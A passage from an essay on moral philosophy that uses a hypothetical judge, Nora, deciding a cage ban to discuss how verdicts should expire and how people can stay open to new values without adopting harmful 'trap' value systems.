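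The city also has to decide what happens when the verdict expires, and either rule favors one side. If cages stay legal until someone votes again, the expiry of Nora's "no" may change nothing. If the ban takes effect unless someone renews her verdict, supporters of cages have to make their case again. A "yes" is also harder to reverse than a "no" in one respect, because farmers who have torn out their cages can't easily put them back.

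### Staying open without catching bad ideas

Reopening a question exposes the judge to new ideas, and some ideas spread easily without being true. People need to consider a wide range of values, or they may settle too early and never find the best ones. But considering more values also makes them more likely to encounter a trap, which is a bad value system that people will probably adopt permanently if they even consider it. If one new value system in twenty were a trap and Nora considered ten of them, she would have about a 40% chance of encountering at least one trap.

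A judge can't avoid being trapped by bad values just by refusing to consider anything persuasive, since the best ideas will probably be persuasive too. One possible safeguard is to listen only to value systems that tell people to keep listening to others. That would exclude a cult that forbids its members to read anything else, but not a subtler ideology that lets them read whatever they like and teaches them to find every objection naive.

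Another possible test is whether a person could still change her mind after adopting an idea. This doesn't require deciding whether the idea is good, but it would also flag some sound values. Many people could never come to accept torturing innocent people for fun, and that doesn't make their opposition a trap.

Different groups could also explore different ideas and compare their conclusions before anyone commits to one. This would limit the damage from a single trap, but the groups would need a way to compare conclusions without drawing each other into the same trap. Nobody can yet look inside a brain, or a detailed simulation of one, and tell whether an argument convinced the person or exploited a weakness, but researchers might one day be able to.

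If Nora declines to hear unfamiliar moral arguments until someone has a reliable safeguard, she keeps her present values, along with any influence advertising has had on them. A city that stops examining its values in this way may still lose the sound ones. Bentham's Bulldog expects values that nobody locks in to drift over long periods towards whichever ones spread best.
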